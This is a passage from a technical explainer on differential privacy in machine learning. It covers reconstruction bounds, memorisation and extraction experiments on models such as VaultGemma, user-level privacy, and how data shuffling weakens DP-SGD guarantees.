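Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, showed that the trade-off curve gives a limit for reconstruction and for two related attacks. In re-identification, as they define it, the attacker produces a description that fits only the target's record. In attribute inference, the attacker recovers one field of the record, such as a diagnosis. If *f* is the trade-off curve, then for all three attacks

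$$\text{chance of success with the model} \;\le\; 1 - f(\kappa).$$

The formula works because any of these attacks can serve as a membership test. If the target's record were not in the training data, the attacker's answer could match it only by luck, with probability at most κ. Treating a match as a sign of membership therefore gives a false positive rate of at most κ, and the trade-off curve already limits the detection rate at that level.

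For Gaussian DP, this means the earlier formula for the best detection rate also gives the limit on reconstruction, with κ in place of the false positive rate. The table shows this limit for a guarantee as strong as that of De and colleagues' run, alongside the limit that the published epsilon of 8 and delta of 0.00001 would give. It assumes that every candidate is equally likely.

| Secret | Chance without the model | Limit from the published pair | Limit from μ = 1.57 |
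|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 99.98% | 94% |
| One of 100 options | 1% | 99.97% | 22% |
| One of 3,790 emoji | 0.026% | 79% | 2.9% |
| Four-digit number | 0.01% | 30% | 1.6% |
| Nine-digit number | 0.0000001% | 0.0013% | 0.0005% |

Balle and colleagues also give a formula for Gaussian noise, which would allow 34 percent instead of 22 percent in the second row. This run satisfies an epsilon of 0 with a delta of 0.57, so the chance of success can rise by at most 57 percentage points for any secret.

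A tighter limit lets a developer add less noise for the same level of risk. Kulynych and colleagues found that they could add about 20 percent less noise than earlier methods required. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of short texts, and required that no reconstruction attack gain more than 15 percentage points over guessing. The model reached 70 percent accuracy with their analysis, up from 52 percent with the earlier one.

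They also reassessed the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which has an epsilon of 10.6 at a delta of 10<sup>−10</sup>. Under a standard analysis, an attacker's chance of success could rise by more than 99 percentage points. An analysis based on Rényi divergence lowers this limit to 73 points, and one based on the trade-off curve lowers it to 52.

### A threshold set by the dimension of the data

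Reconstructing an entire record takes much more information than picking it from a short list. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) measures the leak with a parameter ρ (rho). An algorithm satisfies the guarantee with parameter ρ if the Rényi divergence between its output distributions on neighbouring datasets is at most ρα for every order α above 1. The order controls how much weight the divergence gives to the most revealing outputs. For Gaussian noise, ρ is μ²/2, so a μ of 1.57 gives a ρ of about 1.2.

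ρ also limits how much information the model reveals about one record on average. A ρ of 1.2 corresponds to about 1.8 bits, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Identifying one of 3,790 emoji takes almost 12 bits, and a random nine-digit number takes about 30.

The researchers found that reconstruction becomes possible when ρ is near *d*, the number of values in a record. A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. The first half of their result is a limit on every algorithm and every attack. It takes a simple form if the values in a record are independent and each follows a bell curve centred on zero:

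$$\frac{\text{attacker's expected squared error}}{\text{squared error of the best guess without the model}} \;\ge\; e^{-2\rho/d}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a ρ of 1.2 gives a ratio of at least 0.999, so the model would barely help reconstruct the image. Halving the squared error would take a ρ of at least 1,065, which corresponds to an epsilon above 1,000. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues use the replace-one definition of neighbouring datasets, which could make the ρ of De and colleagues' run up to four times as large, but that would still be only about 5.

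The other half of the result is an attack on linear regression, a model that predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of the inputs. The developer fits the model normally, then adds noise to the finished parameters. Before the noise is added, the pulls of all the records on the parameters cancel out when combined with a penalty that keeps the parameters small. An attacker who knows every other record can add up the known pulls and the penalty, and what remains points in the direction of the missing record. The noise makes that direction less precise, but the researchers prove that the attack recovers the record accurately once ρ is much larger than *d*.

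In tests on photographs of elephants and pandas at several resolutions, the attack began to work when ρ was close to *d*. The error fell gradually around this point. The transition is sharp in the sense that the limit on reconstruction and the point where the attack starts to work are at the same scale of ρ.

Counting pixels can overstate the protection because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If the records vary in only *s* independent directions, the threshold is near *s* instead of *d*. A developer therefore has to estimate *s*, which is harder than counting the values in a record.

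Only the first half of the result applies to deep networks. A deep network with a small ρ resists accurate reconstruction as well as a linear model does, provided the attacker is just as uncertain about the record. But a large ρ does not show that an attack on a deep network would succeed, because the proof of the attack relies on the exact balance at the end of a linear fit. The researchers leave gradient descent and non-linear models to future work.

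Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, calculated limits on how accurately an attacker can reconstruct a record used in DP-SGD training. The limits hold for any network, even if the attacker sees every training step and knows every other record. They compared the attacker's root mean squared error with that of the best guess possible without the model. At an epsilon of 8, the minimum pixel error for the attacker ranged from 68 to 75 percent of that guess's error across four image datasets. On a set of face photographs, the minimum was still 51 percent at an epsilon of 16, where the classifier was only one percentage point less accurate than one trained without differential privacy.

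These percentages probably understate the protection. The method divides an image into blocks and counts all the leaked information against every block. Bourne and Allison identify this as the main reason the limits are loose. But the limits are averages over the population, so they don't rule out a much better reconstruction of a particular image.

### Experiments at very large epsilons

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, tested whether a language model would reveal a number planted in its training data. They added one sentence containing a random nine-digit number to 5 megabytes of financial news, and trained a small model to predict the text one character at a time. They then ranked the planted number among the billion possibilities by the probability the model assigned to each.

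Their measure, exposure, is how much the model helps an attacker guess the secret, in bits. Exposure reaches its maximum, about 30 here, when the planted number ranks first. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, explains that exposure averages about 1 if the model has memorised nothing. A lower test loss in the table means the model predicts new text better.

| Training | Epsilon | Test loss | Exposure |
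|---|---|---|---|
| DP | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| DP | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| DP | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| DP | 200 million | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| DP | 1 billion | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| No DP, same optimiser | none | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| No DP, simpler optimiser | none | 1.86 | 9.5 |

The researchers could extract the number only from the non-private model with an exposure of 31. The highest exposure among the private models, 3.2, could easily be due to chance, since a number that was never in the data would rank that high about one time in nine. Even if it was not due to chance, an attacker would have had to try about 100 million numbers.

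Every private model in the table revealed much less about the number than the non-private model in the last row. Poor learning doesn't explain this, because the private models also predicted text better. Clipping and a very small amount of noise seem to have been enough to stop the model from learning a sentence that appeared only once. But this was a small model with one planted number, and an epsilon of a billion doesn't guarantee that a different secret would be safe or that a better attack would fail.

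A large number of possible values doesn't protect a secret that the model has memorised. Carlini and colleagues found the planted number with about 100,000 queries instead of a billion by building it up digit by digit from the most likely partial numbers. They also trained non-private models on the emails of individual employees at Enron, an American energy company, and extracted three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they examined.

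In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) attacked models trained on 1.3 million radiology images, 10,000 photographs of skin lesions and 131 CT scans of the liver. Their "realistic" attacker could alter the model and the training settings to make reconstruction easier, but knew almost nothing about the images beyond their size. They counted an attack as successful if the structural similarity between an image and its reconstruction was above 80 percent.

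This attacker recovered every image when models were trained without DP and none when they were trained with it, even at an epsilon of 10<sup>12</sup> for the radiology images and 10<sup>9</sup> for the other two sets. The next table shows the models' performance, with a maximum score of 100. For the two classification tasks, a score of zero means the model did no better than guessing. For the liver scans, the score measures how well the area the model marked overlaps the true one.

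| Task | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 10<sup>9</sup> or 10<sup>12</sup> | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying radiology images | 68.8 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| Classifying skin lesions | 37.5 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Marking the liver | 74.7 | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| Marking liver tumours | 3.0 | 29.7 | 28.4 |

An epsilon of 8 made the tumour model almost useless, but an epsilon of a billion did not measurably reduce its performance. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any DP is negligent. The results support using some clipping and noise rather than none, but they don't show that an epsilon of a billion is safe. At that value, the proved upper limit on a worst-case attacker's success was 100 percent. At an epsilon of 8, it was 0.04 percent for the radiology images, 1.2 percent for the skin lesions and 18 percent for the liver scans, where the attacker had only 131 scans to choose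 from.

Stronger attackers succeed at much lower epsilons. Hayes and colleagues gave an attacker every noisy gradient and every training image except the target, but no list of candidates. The attack began to work at epsilons between 100 and 1,000 on handwritten digits and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Balle and colleagues used the finished model instead of the gradients and reconstructed images from small non-private models, but only when they knew the model's initial parameters. Without those parameters, their attack on handwritten digits failed even when they trained it on five million models.

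### Secrets that remain exposed

A large epsilon protects a record only to the extent that the attacker is uncertain about it. A diagnosis may have just two possible values. Under the guarantee in the first row of the earlier table, an attacker could go from 50 to 94 percent certainty about it. Simple Gaussian noise with a μ of 1.57 would allow exactly this increase if the two values produced opposite gradients of the maximum length. Balle and colleagues prove that strong enough protection against exact reconstruction for every possible pair of candidates implies ordinary DP, so a developer who wants to protect such secrets can't preserve accuracy by giving up protection against membership inference.

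Average success rates can hide this problem. Kulynych and colleagues report that the census release raises the chance of inferring a disease that affects one person in 10,000 by less than 0.001 percentage points. But someone who guesses that everybody is healthy is already right 99.99 percent of the time. Even publishing every diagnosis could raise that figure by only 0.01 points, so we can infer little from a tiny rise about the people who have the disease. For a secret such as a four-digit number, which an attacker could guess only one time in 10,000, a Gaussian curve with the same 52-point maximum would allow the attacker's success rate to rise by about 1 point.

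The size of a record is also a misleading guide to how hard it is to reconstruct if the attacker already knows most of it. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car with a four-digit number plate. The photograph may have thousands of pixels, but an attacker who wants the plate has only 10,000 options. A reconstruction could show the plate correctly and still have a large pixel error because the background is wrong.

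Outside knowledge can shorten the list further. In the emoji survey with an epsilon of 9.3, if an observer already knows that someone's true answer is one of two emoji and the survey returns one of those two, the returned emoji is the true answer with a probability of 99.99 percent. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a developer could make a release look safer by assuming that an attacker knows too little at the start. The assumption about the attacker's knowledge therefore needs as much justification as the choice of epsilon.

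Repeating a secret across records weakens its protection fastest. If the same secret appears in *k* records, those records can together move the sum of gradients *k* times as far as one record can, so μ for the group can be up to *k* times as large. The table shows how this changes the limit for a nine-digit number when μ for one record is 1.57.

| Copies in the training data | μ for all copies together | Highest chance of recovering the number |
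|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 3.14 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 4.71 | 10% |
| 4 | 6.28 | 61% |

These are upper limits, and a real attack may be much less successful. But repetition also matters in practice. In one of Carlini and colleagues' non-private models, a planted phrase became extractable once it appeared nine times in the training data. A developer can remove exact duplicates before training, but the same phone number may still appear in dozens of differently worded messages.

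## Whose data does the guarantee cover?

An epsilon covers one unit of data, which the developer may define as a training example, a fixed length of text, a document or everything one person contributed. People whose data fill many units get a weaker guarantee than the published figure suggests, and people whose data entered only an earlier, non-private stage of training get no guarantee. VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 is strict for a single passage of 1,024 tokens, but it guarantees little protection for a phone number that appears on hundreds of web pages.

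### From an example to a person

DP requires training to produce nearly the same distribution of models on neighbouring datasets, which differ by one unit of data. If the unit is a person rather than an email, neighbouring datasets differ by all of that person's emails. The inequality is written the same way for both units, but it is much harder to satisfy when the unit is a person.

Most evaluations of private language models treat each text record as the unit of privacy, according to *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024). A guarantee for each record gives weaker protection to people who wrote more of the records. In the paper's training set of 240,173 Enron emails, the median sender wrote 2 emails and the most prolific wrote 5,049.

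The protected unit can also be a document. Chua and colleagues' second dataset, which contained book summaries, did not name the books' authors, so they protected each book, which could account for as many as 266 records. Such a guarantee doesn't cover an author who wrote several of the books.

A guarantee for each person must also specify which examples count as that person's data. Chua and colleagues counted each email as its sender's data, but an email can also reveal things about its recipients and the people it mentions. If ten coworkers write to each other about someone's illness, a guarantee for each sender does not hide the illness. *It's My Data Too* (2025) therefore studies training in which each example belongs to several people. Limiting each person's contribution is then more complicated, because one email counts towards several people's limits.

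Attackers can exploit the difference between protecting each example and protecting each person. *User Inference Attacks on LLMs* describes an attacker who can query a fine-tuned model and has a few samples of someone's writing, not necessarily from the training data. The attacker tries to tell whether the developer used any of that person's data, and succeeds most often with people who contributed a lot of text or whose text is unlike everyone else's.

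### How protection weakens with each copy

Suppose the same secret appears in *k* records. Let *D*<sub>0</sub> be the full dataset, and remove the *k* records one at a time to reach *D*<sub>k</sub>. Each removal can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most *e* to the power epsilon, so if delta is zero,

$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \;\le\; \dots \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_k) \in S].$$

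This is why the epsilon for a group of *k* records is at most *k* times the epsilon for one. When delta is above zero, each removal also adds a delta, and the later factors multiply it. The total is

$$\delta\,\bigl(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + e^{2\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\bigr).$$

This sum grows quickly. If the guarantee for one copy has an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 0.00001, the guarantee for two copies has an epsilon of 16 and a delta of 0.03. For three copies, the formula gives a delta of about 89, and any delta of 1 or more guarantees nothing.

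Gaussian DP gives a more useful bound: for any algorithm that satisfies it, μ for *k* records is at most *k* times the μ for one record. For example, in a single training step without random sampling, μ is 1/σ for one record. If the gradients of *k* copies all point in the same direction, they can move the sum of gradients *k* times as far, which raises μ to *k*/σ.

For simple Gaussian noise with an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 0.00001, μ is 1.67 for one record and 5.0 for three copies. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the best attack could detect 26 percent of single records but 99.6 percent of secrets that appear three times.

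### What VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 covers

To train VaultGemma, Google cut long documents into sequences of 1,024 tokens and packed short documents together into sequences of the same length. The guarantee, an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, covers a single sequence. A long report is therefore split across many sequences, and several short web pages may share one.

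Google also gave some sources more weight than others. According to the *VaultGemma* technical report, a single document could enter the training mixture up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. If this produced repeated sequences, each repeat counts as a separate unit under the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover whatever text Google used to build the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Google reused the tokenizer from earlier Gemma models and describes it as non-private.

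VaultGemma's published guarantee corresponds to a μ of about 0.33 if we treat it as simple Gaussian noise. Multiplying this by seven gives about 2.3. The table compares this approximation with the general rule.

| Copies | Epsilon and delta from the general rule | Approximate μ | Highest detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.33 | 2.3% |
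| 2 | 4 and 9 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.66 | 5% |
| 7 | 14 and 0.00002 | 2.3 | about 50% |
| 20 | no guarantee | 6.6 | over 99.9% |

The last two columns are approximate because Google published one pair of epsilon and delta, not the whole trade-off curve. They are probably too pessimistic, because each sequence enters a batch so rarely, and the noise multiplier is so low, that the epsilon of 2 mostly reflects extremely unlikely outputs. A rough calculation from the published training settings suggests that, at false positive rates around 1 percent, μ is nearer 0.05 for one sequence and 0.3 for seven. On that estimate, a passage would need around 30 copies to be as exposed as one image in De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run. Popular web text can easily have that many, since websites copy from each other and Google's limit of seven covers only repeats from its own sampling.

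In its *VaultGemma* announcement, Google says that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. Google adds that a guarantee for each user would be better wherever data map clearly to users. The *VaultGemma* product page is less clear. It describes training that prevents "memorization and leaking of training data examples", which a reader could easily take as a guarantee for each person.

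### Two tests of what VaultGemma memorised

Google ran the standard extraction test on VaultGemma, giving it the first half of a 100-token training passage and checking whether it produced the second half. It used about a million passages, drawn uniformly from different parts of the training data, and found no exact matches and no near matches, defined as differing by up to 10 percent. Every non-private Gemma model showed some memorisation in the same test. If the samples were independent, the true rate for VaultGemma would be below about three in a million, with 95 percent confidence.

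Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test mostly missed the passages a model is most likely to memorise. In 2026, they tested 14,460 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each passage appears there at least five times, and its first half has only one continuation in the collection. They excluded passages that simply repeat themselves.

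| Model | Exact completions, one attempt |
|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% |

VaultGemma completed about 30 percent fewer passages than Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained with a similar recipe but without DP. DP may not explain the whole difference, because Gemma 2 2B is about twice as large and larger models memorise more. With five attempts at each passage, VaultGemma's completion rate rose to 9.8 percent and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6 percent.

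These results do not violate VaultGemma's guarantee, which allows the model to learn text that appears in many sequences. Diwan and colleagues also could not confirm that Google trained VaultGemma on the Pile. The model may have learned the text from other copies on the web, and it may have guessed some of the more predictable passages. But guessing can't explain every case, because VaultGemma also produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 effectively random characters, when given the first half.

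Diwan and colleagues also tried to extract personal details by asking for the phone number, email address or billing address of people with common first names. In 2 of 200 queries, the answer contained details that they matched to real people through web searches. They could not confirm where these details came from, and they say the result is not calibrated evidence of memorisation. The 1 percent rate is also very rough, because they combined six templates with ten names, which gives at most 60 different prompts. They always took the model's most likely answer, so repeating a prompt added no new information.

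Repeated secrets do not always leak in practice, even when the formal guarantee gives them no meaningful protection. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, repeating each 1 to 50 times. The attacker knew the text before each detail and asked the model to continue it. Without DP, the attack recovered at least half of the details repeated 10 times from Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and at least half of those repeated 50 times from Gemma 3 1B. It recovered less than half from VaultGemma at every repetition count.

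With DP at an epsilon of 5 per example, the attack recovered nothing from any of the four models. The general rule would give 50 copies an epsilon of 250, which guarantees nothing, so this protection comes from the difficulty of the attack, not from the proof. Only 80 different details appeared 50 times, and a better attack might have recovered some of them. Clipping without noise was less reliable. It raised the number of repetitions needed to recover half the details from 10 to 50 for Llama and from 10 to 20 for Gemma 2, but made no difference for Gemma 3.

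### Training with a guarantee for each person

A developer who knows which person each example came from can protect everything that person contributed. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to do this.

The simpler way to protect all of a person's examples is to limit how many each person contributes, run ordinary DP-SGD on what remains, and add enough noise to hide that maximum number of examples. Another way is to sample people instead of examples. For each person in the batch, the algorithm averages the gradients of several of that person's examples and clips the average to a length of at most *C*, then adds noise to the sum over people. Each person is then treated as a single record is in ordinary DP-SGD, so a standard privacy accountant gives the epsilon directly.

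Both methods need more noise for the same epsilon. When batches are a fairly large share of the data, the noise in the averaged gradient is inversely proportional to the number of units. The Enron training set has about 13 times as many emails as senders, so protecting senders instead of emails makes the noise about 13 times as large. Averaging offsets some of this increase in noise when a person's examples push the model in different directions, because their gradients partly cancel and the shorter average allows a smaller clipping norm. It doesn't help if the examples are nearly identical.

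Limiting contributions also wastes data. A limit of 10 emails per sender discards 5,039 of the 5,049 emails from Enron's most prolific sender. Sampling people avoids some of this waste, because the computer can draw different emails each time it selects the same sender. Chua and colleagues got their best results from this method by joining all of a person's text and drawing a random chunk at each step.

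Better accounting has made the simpler method more practical. For ordinary DP-SGD, Charles and colleagues calculated the exact epsilon for a person with several examples. It grew almost in proportion to the number of examples, whereas under the general rule it grew exponentially. Their calculation uses the fact that each example enters a batch independently, so a person's examples rarely all appear in the same batch. Ganesh and Charles (2025) report in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that earlier work added orders of magnitude more noise than necessary.

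How much quality drops depends heavily on the data. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model (125 million parameters) by sampling senders or books. The table shows perplexity (lower is better).

| Epsilon for each sender or book | Enron emails | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 27.4 |
| 1 | 33.4 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 27.2 |
| 8 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| No noise | 18.6 | 24.1 |

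For the book summaries, adding any noise at all raised perplexity much more than reducing epsilon from 8 to 0.5 did. For the emails, both changes raised it a lot. At all four epsilons, the simpler method did almost as well as sampling people, with perplexities within 0.2 of those in the table.

Charles and colleagues worked with a larger model of 350 million parameters and with datasets of up to hundreds of thousands of users, including posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. Both methods improved on the model they started from, and sampling people usually worked better. The 2024 paper's abstract says that sampling people is significantly better when privacy has to be strict, but the researchers' 2025 article lists stricter privacy on a dataset of news articles as an exception to its usual advantage.

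### Public pretraining and private fine-tuning

These experiments applied DP only to fine-tuning, after the models had learned general language from other text without DP. Ganesh and Charles give two reasons for this approach: training the whole model privately may take too much computation, and developers are more likely to need sensitive data for fine-tuning than for pretraining.

Pretraining on public data also greatly improves accuracy. Private training from scratch had reached about 39 percent on ImageNet at an epsilon of 8. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) cites a model that reached 86.8 percent at an epsilon of 1 after pretraining without DP on 4 billion web images. For language, *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that private fine-tuning of models such as BERT and GPT-2 caused only modest drops in performance.

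The epsilon of 1 covers only the images used in fine-tuning. The 4 billion web images used in pretraining are not protected, and private fine-tuning does not erase what a model has already memorised. A record that appears in both stages isn't protected either, because under the composition rule its total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for the two stages, and ordinary pretraining has no finite epsilon. Cyffers therefore argues that developers should count such duplicates when they calculate the guarantee. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, likewise warn that overlap between the two datasets can undermine privacy despite DP.

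### Whether to call such a model private

Tramèr and colleagues object to the label "privacy-preserving" for these models. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with an epsilon of 0.1 and promises that the model is private. A user called Peter W. types his name, and the model completes it with his phone number. The company replies that the number came from the pretraining data, so the guarantee still holds. The company is invented, but GPT-2 had memorised the phone number of a real Peter W. from a document he once submitted to the government.

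Tramèr and colleagues dispute the defense that the harm came from whoever made the number public. They argue that people post information for a particular purpose, and that a model can spread it far beyond that setting. They compare this to doxing, where someone gathers scattered personal details and makes them easy to find. Some information online was also never meant to be public. For example, GPT-2's training data included a transcript of a private group chat, whose participants probably did not know that anyone had recorded it.

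Tramèr and colleagues doubt that developers can solve this problem by explaining the guarantee better, because people already struggle to understand DP when it covers all the data. They worry that leaks from models labelled private would reduce trust in DP where it does protect everyone, as in a census, though they offer no direct evidence for this prediction. Their narrower point is hard to dispute. The word "private" on its own suggests that everyone in the training data is protected, but the guarantee covers only the people in the fine-tuning set.

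They also question whether the accuracy gains would carry over to sensitive data. Every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognise cats and aeroplanes before it trains on any "private" images. OpenAI's CLIP model reaches 96.2 percent on CIFAR-10 without training on it. On one medical image test, a similar model trained on web images scored 59.6 percent, only slightly better than guessing.

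Later results partly answer this objection. In 2023 Berrada and colleagues pretrained models on large general image collections, fine-tuned them privately on chest X-rays, and came close to the best non-private results. In a later version of their paper, the critics accept this as evidence that public pretraining can help in specialised fields, but note that the study did not train a private model from scratch for comparison. Mokhtari and colleagues' results on retinal scans also suggest that public pretraining helps. At an epsilon of 8, their publicly pretrained network scored far higher than one trained without public data, but the second network was also smaller, so the comparison is imperfect.

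Tramèr and colleagues' last concern is that the most accurate pretrained models are too large for personal devices, so users must send their data to a company's servers. Relying on these models protects the people in the training set but exposes users' data to the company. The concern has weakened as smaller models have improved, which the later version of the critique acknowledges.

VaultGemma addresses the main criticism by using DP in pretraining as well. Its technical report, citing Tramèr and colleagues, warns that private fine-tuning alone can create a false sense of security. Google recommends the model as a base for fine-tuning on sensitive data such as health records. But Tramèr and colleagues also warned that protecting short pieces of text is not enough unless developers first remove every repeated reference to a sensitive fact. If a hospital fine-tuned VaultGemma with DP for each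 patient, that guarantee would cover each patient in the hospital's records, while the pretraining guarantee would cover each 1,024-token sequence of web text. If a patient's diagnosis also appeared on many websites, the model could still have learned it during pretraining.

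## Does training follow the procedure that the proof assumes?

Training often departs from the procedure that the proof assumes. The usual proof assumes that every record enters each batch independently, that the added noise is exactly Gaussian, and that the developer trains on the data only once. Many developers shuffle their data instead of sampling it, and audits of published settings have found epsilons as high as 12.7 where the claimed value was 3. Trial runs before the final one, the rounding of numbers, and the way a program divides the noisy sum can also weaken the guarantee. Each problem has a known fix, but developers usually have to apply it before training starts.

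### Why shuffled batches leak more

Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, which hardware handles badly. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, note that a new batch size can force the software to recompile the model's calculations, and that Google's TPU chips need inputs of a fixed shape. Poisson sampling also requires random access to the data, which is slow when the dataset doesn't fit in memory. Most developers therefore shuffle the dataset, cut it into equal batches and work through them in order. One complete pass is called an epoch. Abadi and colleagues, who introduced DP-SGD in 2016, wrote that batches come from shuffling in practice and that they assumed independent sampling to make the analysis easier.

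Shuffling leaks more because the other records in a batch can reveal where the target is. Suppose a model has one parameter, the clipping norm is 1 and each batch has 100 records. The target's gradient is +1 and every other record's is −1. Before noise is added, every batch without the target sums to −100. The target's batch has 99 other records, so it sums to −98 with the target included, or −99 if a blank record replaces it. Both totals differ from −100, and an attacker who spots the difference can ignore all the other batches, so the random choice of batch hides very little.

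Under Poisson sampling, each record enters a batch independently, so the other records in a batch give no information about whether the target is in it. The target may also never enter any batch. If each record is used once per epoch on average, about 37 percent of records go unused in the first epoch, whereas shuffling uses every record exactly once per epoch.

An attacker can find the target's batch only if the noise is low. With a noise multiplier of 0.5, the target's batch in the example stands out by two to four standard deviations. Among 10,000 batches, the largest deviation due to chance is typically about 3.9 standard deviations, so the target's batch is often among those that stand out most. With a noise multiplier of 10, it stands out by at most 0.2 standard deviations, which is too little to notice.

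Chua and colleagues used this example to prove lower limits on the epsilon of shuffled training. For one epoch of 10,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and a delta of one in a million, Poisson sampling has an epsilon below 1.96. Shuffling has an epsilon above 10.99, almost the same as when the records are taken in a fixed order. At a noise multiplier of 1.3, both values are small but the ratio between them is larger, with an epsilon below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

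Shuffling can have a stronger guarantee than Poisson sampling at very large epsilons, where the rare cases in which a Poisson-sampled record enters several batches in one epoch matter most. But its guarantee can also be weaker, so a developer can't assume that a Poisson epsilon is a safe overestimate for shuffled data.

### Claimed and measured epsilons

The lower limits come from a simplified algorithm that adds up numbers instead of gradients. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) audited the same kind of algorithm with 101 combinations of settings from two published studies. In the first, on image classification, De and colleagues disclosed that they shuffled the data but reported epsilons calculated for Poisson sampling. In the second, on language models, Li and colleagues used code with a standard data loader that shuffles.

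About two-thirds of the combinations showed a substantial gap. The table gives the largest gap for each dataset, at a delta of 0.00001. The last four datasets contain text.

| Dataset | Noise multiplier | Batches per epoch | Epochs | Claimed epsilon | Measured lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places-365 (photographs) | 1.00 | 440 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3.00 | 11 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
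| SST-2 | 0.79 | 117 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI | 0.87 | 195 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| MNLI | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat | 0.82 | 254 | 30 | 2.99 | 11.08 |

The gaps are large where the noise multiplier is low and the batches are a small share of the dataset, as expected from the batch-spotting argument. The highest figures may still be too low, because this method can't establish an epsilon much above 14 with the ten million observations used in each audit.

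These audits assume an attacker who chooses the gradient of every record in the dataset, which would ruin a real model. Annamalai and colleagues therefore trained small models on 10,000 real records and limited the attacker's control. One attacker inserted the target's gradient in one batch and a single opposing gradient in each of the others. With batches of 100 clothing images and claimed epsilons of 1, 2 and 4, the lower limits were 3.46, 4.66 and 5.78. With batches of 1,000 and a claimed epsilon of 1, the lower limit was 0.96, so that audit found no violation.

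With a weaker attacker, who inserted only the target's gradient, the measured leakage never exceeded the claimed epsilon. This attacker could see every training step, so someone with only the finished model would probably do worse. The audits disprove the claimed guarantees, which must hold against the strongest attacker, but they don't show that shuffling has exposed anyone to a practical attack.

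Some programs shuffle less thoroughly. When a dataset is too large for memory, common software draws records at random from a small buffer and replaces each one with the next record in the file, so a record near the end of the file can't appear in an early batch. Other programs form the batches first and then shuffle their order, which keeps the same records together. Annamalai and colleagues found 290 public code files that batch before shuffling and about 10,800 that shuffle first. The files were for non-private training, but developers often build private training on top of such code.

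| Claimed epsilon | Full shuffle | Shuffle within a buffer of 1,000 | Batches formed before shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 1.12 | 1.86 |
| 0.4 | 1.80 | 2.51 | 3.06 |

The buffer column shows results for a simpler version that shuffles each block of 1,000 records separately. The last column shows results for the stronger attacker, who controls every gradient. Against full shuffling, that attacker's lower limits were 0.09, 0.28 and 1.61, so the extra leakage comes from the order of operations, not the attacker's strength.

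### What a shuffled model can still claim

A developer who has already shuffled can use the guarantee for batches in a fixed order, because shuffling never makes that guarantee worse. Each record then contributes once per epoch, and the random choice of batch earns no credit. After *E* epochs with a noise multiplier of σ, the result is Gaussian DP with

$$\mu = \frac{\sqrt{E}}{\sigma}.$$

De and colleagues trained their most accurate CIFAR-10 model for about 655 passes over the data with a noise multiplier of 9.4, so this formula gives a μ of about 2.7. At their delta, that corresponds to an epsilon of about 15, rather than the published 8. An attack with a false positive rate of 1 percent could detect up to 65 percent of members, compared with up to 22 percent under Poisson sampling. The μ of 1.57 given earlier for this run therefore applies only to a Poisson-sampled version of it.

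The true epsilon is probably much closer to 8 than to 15. In the CIFAR-10 row of the table, where the noise multiplier was only 3, the measured epsilon was 2 percent above the claim. The larger multiplier in De and colleagues' best run would make the target's batch even harder to find. But this estimate is an inference from audits, and nobody has proved a tight upper limit for shuffling. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that the best existing proofs often gave no better limit for shuffling than for a fixed order.

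### Poisson sampling with a fixed batch size

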